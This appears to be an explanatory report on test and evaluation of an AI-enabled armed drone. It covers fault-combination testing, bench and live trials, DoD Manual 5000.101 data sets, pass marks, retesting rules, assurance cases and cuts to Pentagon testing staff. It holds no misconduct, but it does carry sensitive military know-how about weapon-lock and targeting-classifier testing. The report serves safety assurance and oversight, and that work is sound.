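The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. Testing 20 kinds of fault in each of seven mission phases takes 140 tests. Testing every pair of faults adds 1,330, and testing every group of three adds 7,980. At two minutes per test, an automated test bench can run the pairs in 44 hours but needs 11 days for the groups of three. Testing all the pairs and a random sample of the larger groups is a reasonable compromise. After every software change, testers should rerun any case that has ever failed.

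### Simulation, test bench and live flights

The guidebook recommends starting with fully simulated tests and adding real equipment and people as the system matures. Simulation is well suited to testing the aircraft's decision rules, because testers can run thousands of missions and check whether the software picks the right action from the phase table. It provides weaker evidence about the classifier, because simulated images differ from real ones.

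On a test bench with hardware in the loop, the real flight computer receives simulated sensor data. This reveals timing problems. Software that locks the weapon in 0.3 seconds on an office computer may take 0.7 seconds on a flight computer that is also running the classifier.

Live flights add wind, vibration and a real radio link, but there are too few of them to prove a low failure rate. Twenty flights without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 14 percent. Live flights are mainly useful for checking the bench. Testers should use the bench to predict the result of each flight, then compare the prediction with what happened. If the bench predicts a lock in 0.3 seconds and the flights average 0.45, the aircraft still meets its half-second limit on average, but the bench underestimates the lock time, and its thousands of successful trials are weak evidence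 until testers find out why.

DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live tests, which makes validated simulations necessary. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems because their failures pose a different risk to human life. Adapted rules could allow more test flights, though an armed uncrewed aircraft can still kill people on the ground.

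### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

Operational testing examines whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists the manual's parent instruction under its original date of December 9, 2024. A program should check for newer versions of the manual and the instruction.

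The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers, so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The fourth is the independent test set, which testers withhold from the developers. It has no examples in common with the other three, represents real operations and allows for erroneous inputs. It also includes out-of-distribution examples, which differ from the training data. For the aircraft, these could be images of combine harvesters or images taken in haze.

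The manual does not specify what share of the examples must be unfamiliar, so the contract should require separate results for the unfamiliar ones, as it does for unknown objects.

Testers also have to consider how compression for the final hardware affects the model, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. After fielding, testers support monitoring that can disengage the system or return it to a safer mode. The manual's metrics for the model are accuracy, precision (the share of "armored vehicle" labels that are right) and recall (the share of armored vehicles that get the label). Program staff who want to test calibration or selective risk have to add them to the test plan.

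### Language models outside the manual

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Neither document would therefore cover a language model that summarizes the patrol's reports and suggests which vehicle to examine first.

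Such a tool is plausible. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The cases GAO examined included agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps.

A program must still test a language model despite the exclusion, but it has to write the procedure itself. It can still test on withheld data. For example, testers could ask 208 questions whose answers are not in the patrol's records and allow the model to invent answers to at most 5. Passing would show with 95 percent confidence that the model invents answers to fewer than 5 percent of such questions. Because the answers can vary, testers should ask each question several times in fresh sessions and count it as failed if any answer is invented.

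The model should have no technical means of changing a label or unlocking the weapon. Even then, a confidently worded summary can persuade an operator to approve a strike, so testers should compare operators' decisions with and without the summaries, as they do for the confidence display.

The gap is easier to manage for an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning, because testers can still verify the monitor, switch and backup that limit what it does.

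### Pass marks for the aircraft

This table brings together the main tests of the aircraft's four responses. The numbers are placeholders, as before:

| Response | Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Compare scores with ground records, using the flight computer | 10,000 unseen images from at least 100 patrols | In each group of 500 or more answers, accuracy at most 5 points below the score and 10 above; at most 29 errors in 2,000 "armored vehicle, 0.99" answers |
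| Abstention | Replay recordings from new places | 20 hours, or about 12,000 detections | At most 5% of labels wrong; at most 120 referrals in any hour and 12 in any five minutes; at least 60% of armored vehicles correctly labeled |
| Safe state | Cut the link on a test bench and in flight | 2,995 bench trials and 20 flights | No failure to cancel the approval and lock the weapon in time; correct full sequence on every flight |
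| Handover | Send unannounced requests to operators in a simulator | 208 requests, four to each of 52 operators | At most 5 late or unacceptable choices |

If the answers are independent, the handover test shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of requests go wrong. Testing with many operators helps, because one slow person could otherwise account for most of the failures.

A further clause can cover the whole sequence:

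Testers shall run 208 simulated 20-minute missions with the real flight computer and trained operators who do not know which fault will occur. An independent team shall choose the faults, including pairs of faults, and their timing. In at least 203 of the missions, the aircraft shall reach its safe state in time or carry out an acceptable choice by the operator. It shall never release a weapon without a valid approval in any mission.

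These missions take 69 hours. Even if none ends in an unapproved release, they show only that fewer than 1.5 percent of missions like these end in one. Showing a much lower rate requires the automated bench, which can run thousands of trials without an operator.

### Which changes require a new test

A test result applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions. The manual requires programs to plan which measures they will evaluate again after changes such as new sensors or data feeds, and to monitor for changes in the design or environment. For the aircraft, the rules could be:

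| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining or new compression | Confidence, abstention, unknown objects and a short run of the whole sequence |
| New camera | The same tests, plus injected camera faults and the monitors' alarm limits |
| New theater | Confidence and abstention on local images, unknown objects found there, and link loss under the expected jamming |
| Change to a monitor, the switch or the weapon lock | All safe-state tests and the whole sequence |
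| New operator display or more aircraft per operator | Handover, operators' strike decisions and the whole sequence |

A retrained model needs a new test even if the training images stay the same, because repeated training runs can produce different models, according to the manual. A move to a new theater also requires a new test, because the base rates, scenery and civilian vehicles change even though the software does not.

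The guidebook recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest so that small changes require less retesting. If a new map color cannot affect the weapon lock, testers need not repeat the 2,995 trials. They do need evidence that the isolation works, such as a test in which the map software crashes and the lock still engages.

Frequent retraining also makes the secret images less reliable as a test, even if testers replace some of them for each attempt. Testers can slow this by reporting only "pass" or "fail" for each requirement instead of telling the supplier which images the classifier got wrong.

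### Recording what nobody could test

Some conditions will remain untested, such as an enemy's next jammer. An assurance case can keep track of them. It is a documented argument that starts with a broad claim about the system, breaks it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. One entry for the aircraft could read:

> **Claim:** If the link fails before release, the aircraft locks its weapon.
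> **Evidence:** The lock worked in all 2,995 trials on the test bench and all 20 flights.
> **Defeater:** The trials used a silent radio, but jamming can also damage messages.
> **Response:** The aircraft rejected all 2,995 damaged messages that testers sent.
> **Open defeater:** Nobody has tested the lock below −30 °C.
> **Response:** Crews shall not arm the aircraft if the forecast along its route is colder than −25 °C.

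An open defeater can lead to a limit on use, as here, or to an extra monitor. If neither is practical, a named official should accept the risk in writing. Otherwise, people can easily overlook an untested condition because the average result is good.

According to the guidebook, assurance cases take a lot of work, and it is hard to calculate how much confidence to place in the whole argument. A supplier has a reason to leave out awkward defeaters, so the independent test team should write its own list.

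### Do test offices have the staff and tools?

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the US Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without significantly better testing. In 2025, CNAS recommended giving testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that programs do not each build their own. It also called for measures that testers can apply to principles such as "equitable", and for contracts that identify which parts of a system use AI.

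Staffing then got worse when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts at DOT&E in May 2025. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programs per position still rose from 3.0 to 3.8.

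GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but staff reported that they had too many programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also said weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Some worried that the military services could use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid certain tests. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 active efforts on that route as of February 2026.

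The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by the same month (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are.

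Outsiders can also see less than before. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website and how two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026. A buyer should therefore not assume that a central office will catch what the program's own testers miss. The contract should fund an independent team and include the right to inspect the training data and the model.

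### Is there time for these tests?

Hegseth's order described DOT&E as a drag on getting the best weapons to troops quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The argument for speed has some force because troops who wait for a useful aircraft may die without it, and an enemy can change its jamming or camouflage within weeks, making last year's test results less relevant.

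Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that rushing AI into the field to stay ahead of China is risky, because troops will discover its failures in battle and the enemy will try to counter it. A rough calculation supports his warning. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 flight hours would appear about once a year in a single prototype flying 20 hours a week, but almost daily in a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 8 hours a day.

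Most of the aircraft's tests also take less time than their size suggests. At 15 seconds each, 2,995 link losses take 12.5 hours. The 1,500 hours of fault-free recordings take a little over six days on ten test benches, and the 208 missions take about nine working days. Collecting images from 100 patrols, with ground records of every vehicle, takes much longer, but the buyer can start as soon as the contract is signed.

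The lack of time therefore does little to justify skipping tests, though it is a good reason not to leave them all to the end. A separate GAO review found that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes with the most spending, one of them the middle tier, largely omitted practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds.

If commanders need the aircraft before the tests are complete, they can field it with labeling switched off and leave all identification to the operator. The operator could examine only 180 of the 600 detections an hour and would miss many armored vehicles, but an untested classifier could not mislabel a civilian one. The weapon lock would still have to pass its bench trials before the aircraft is fielded, but these take less than a day.
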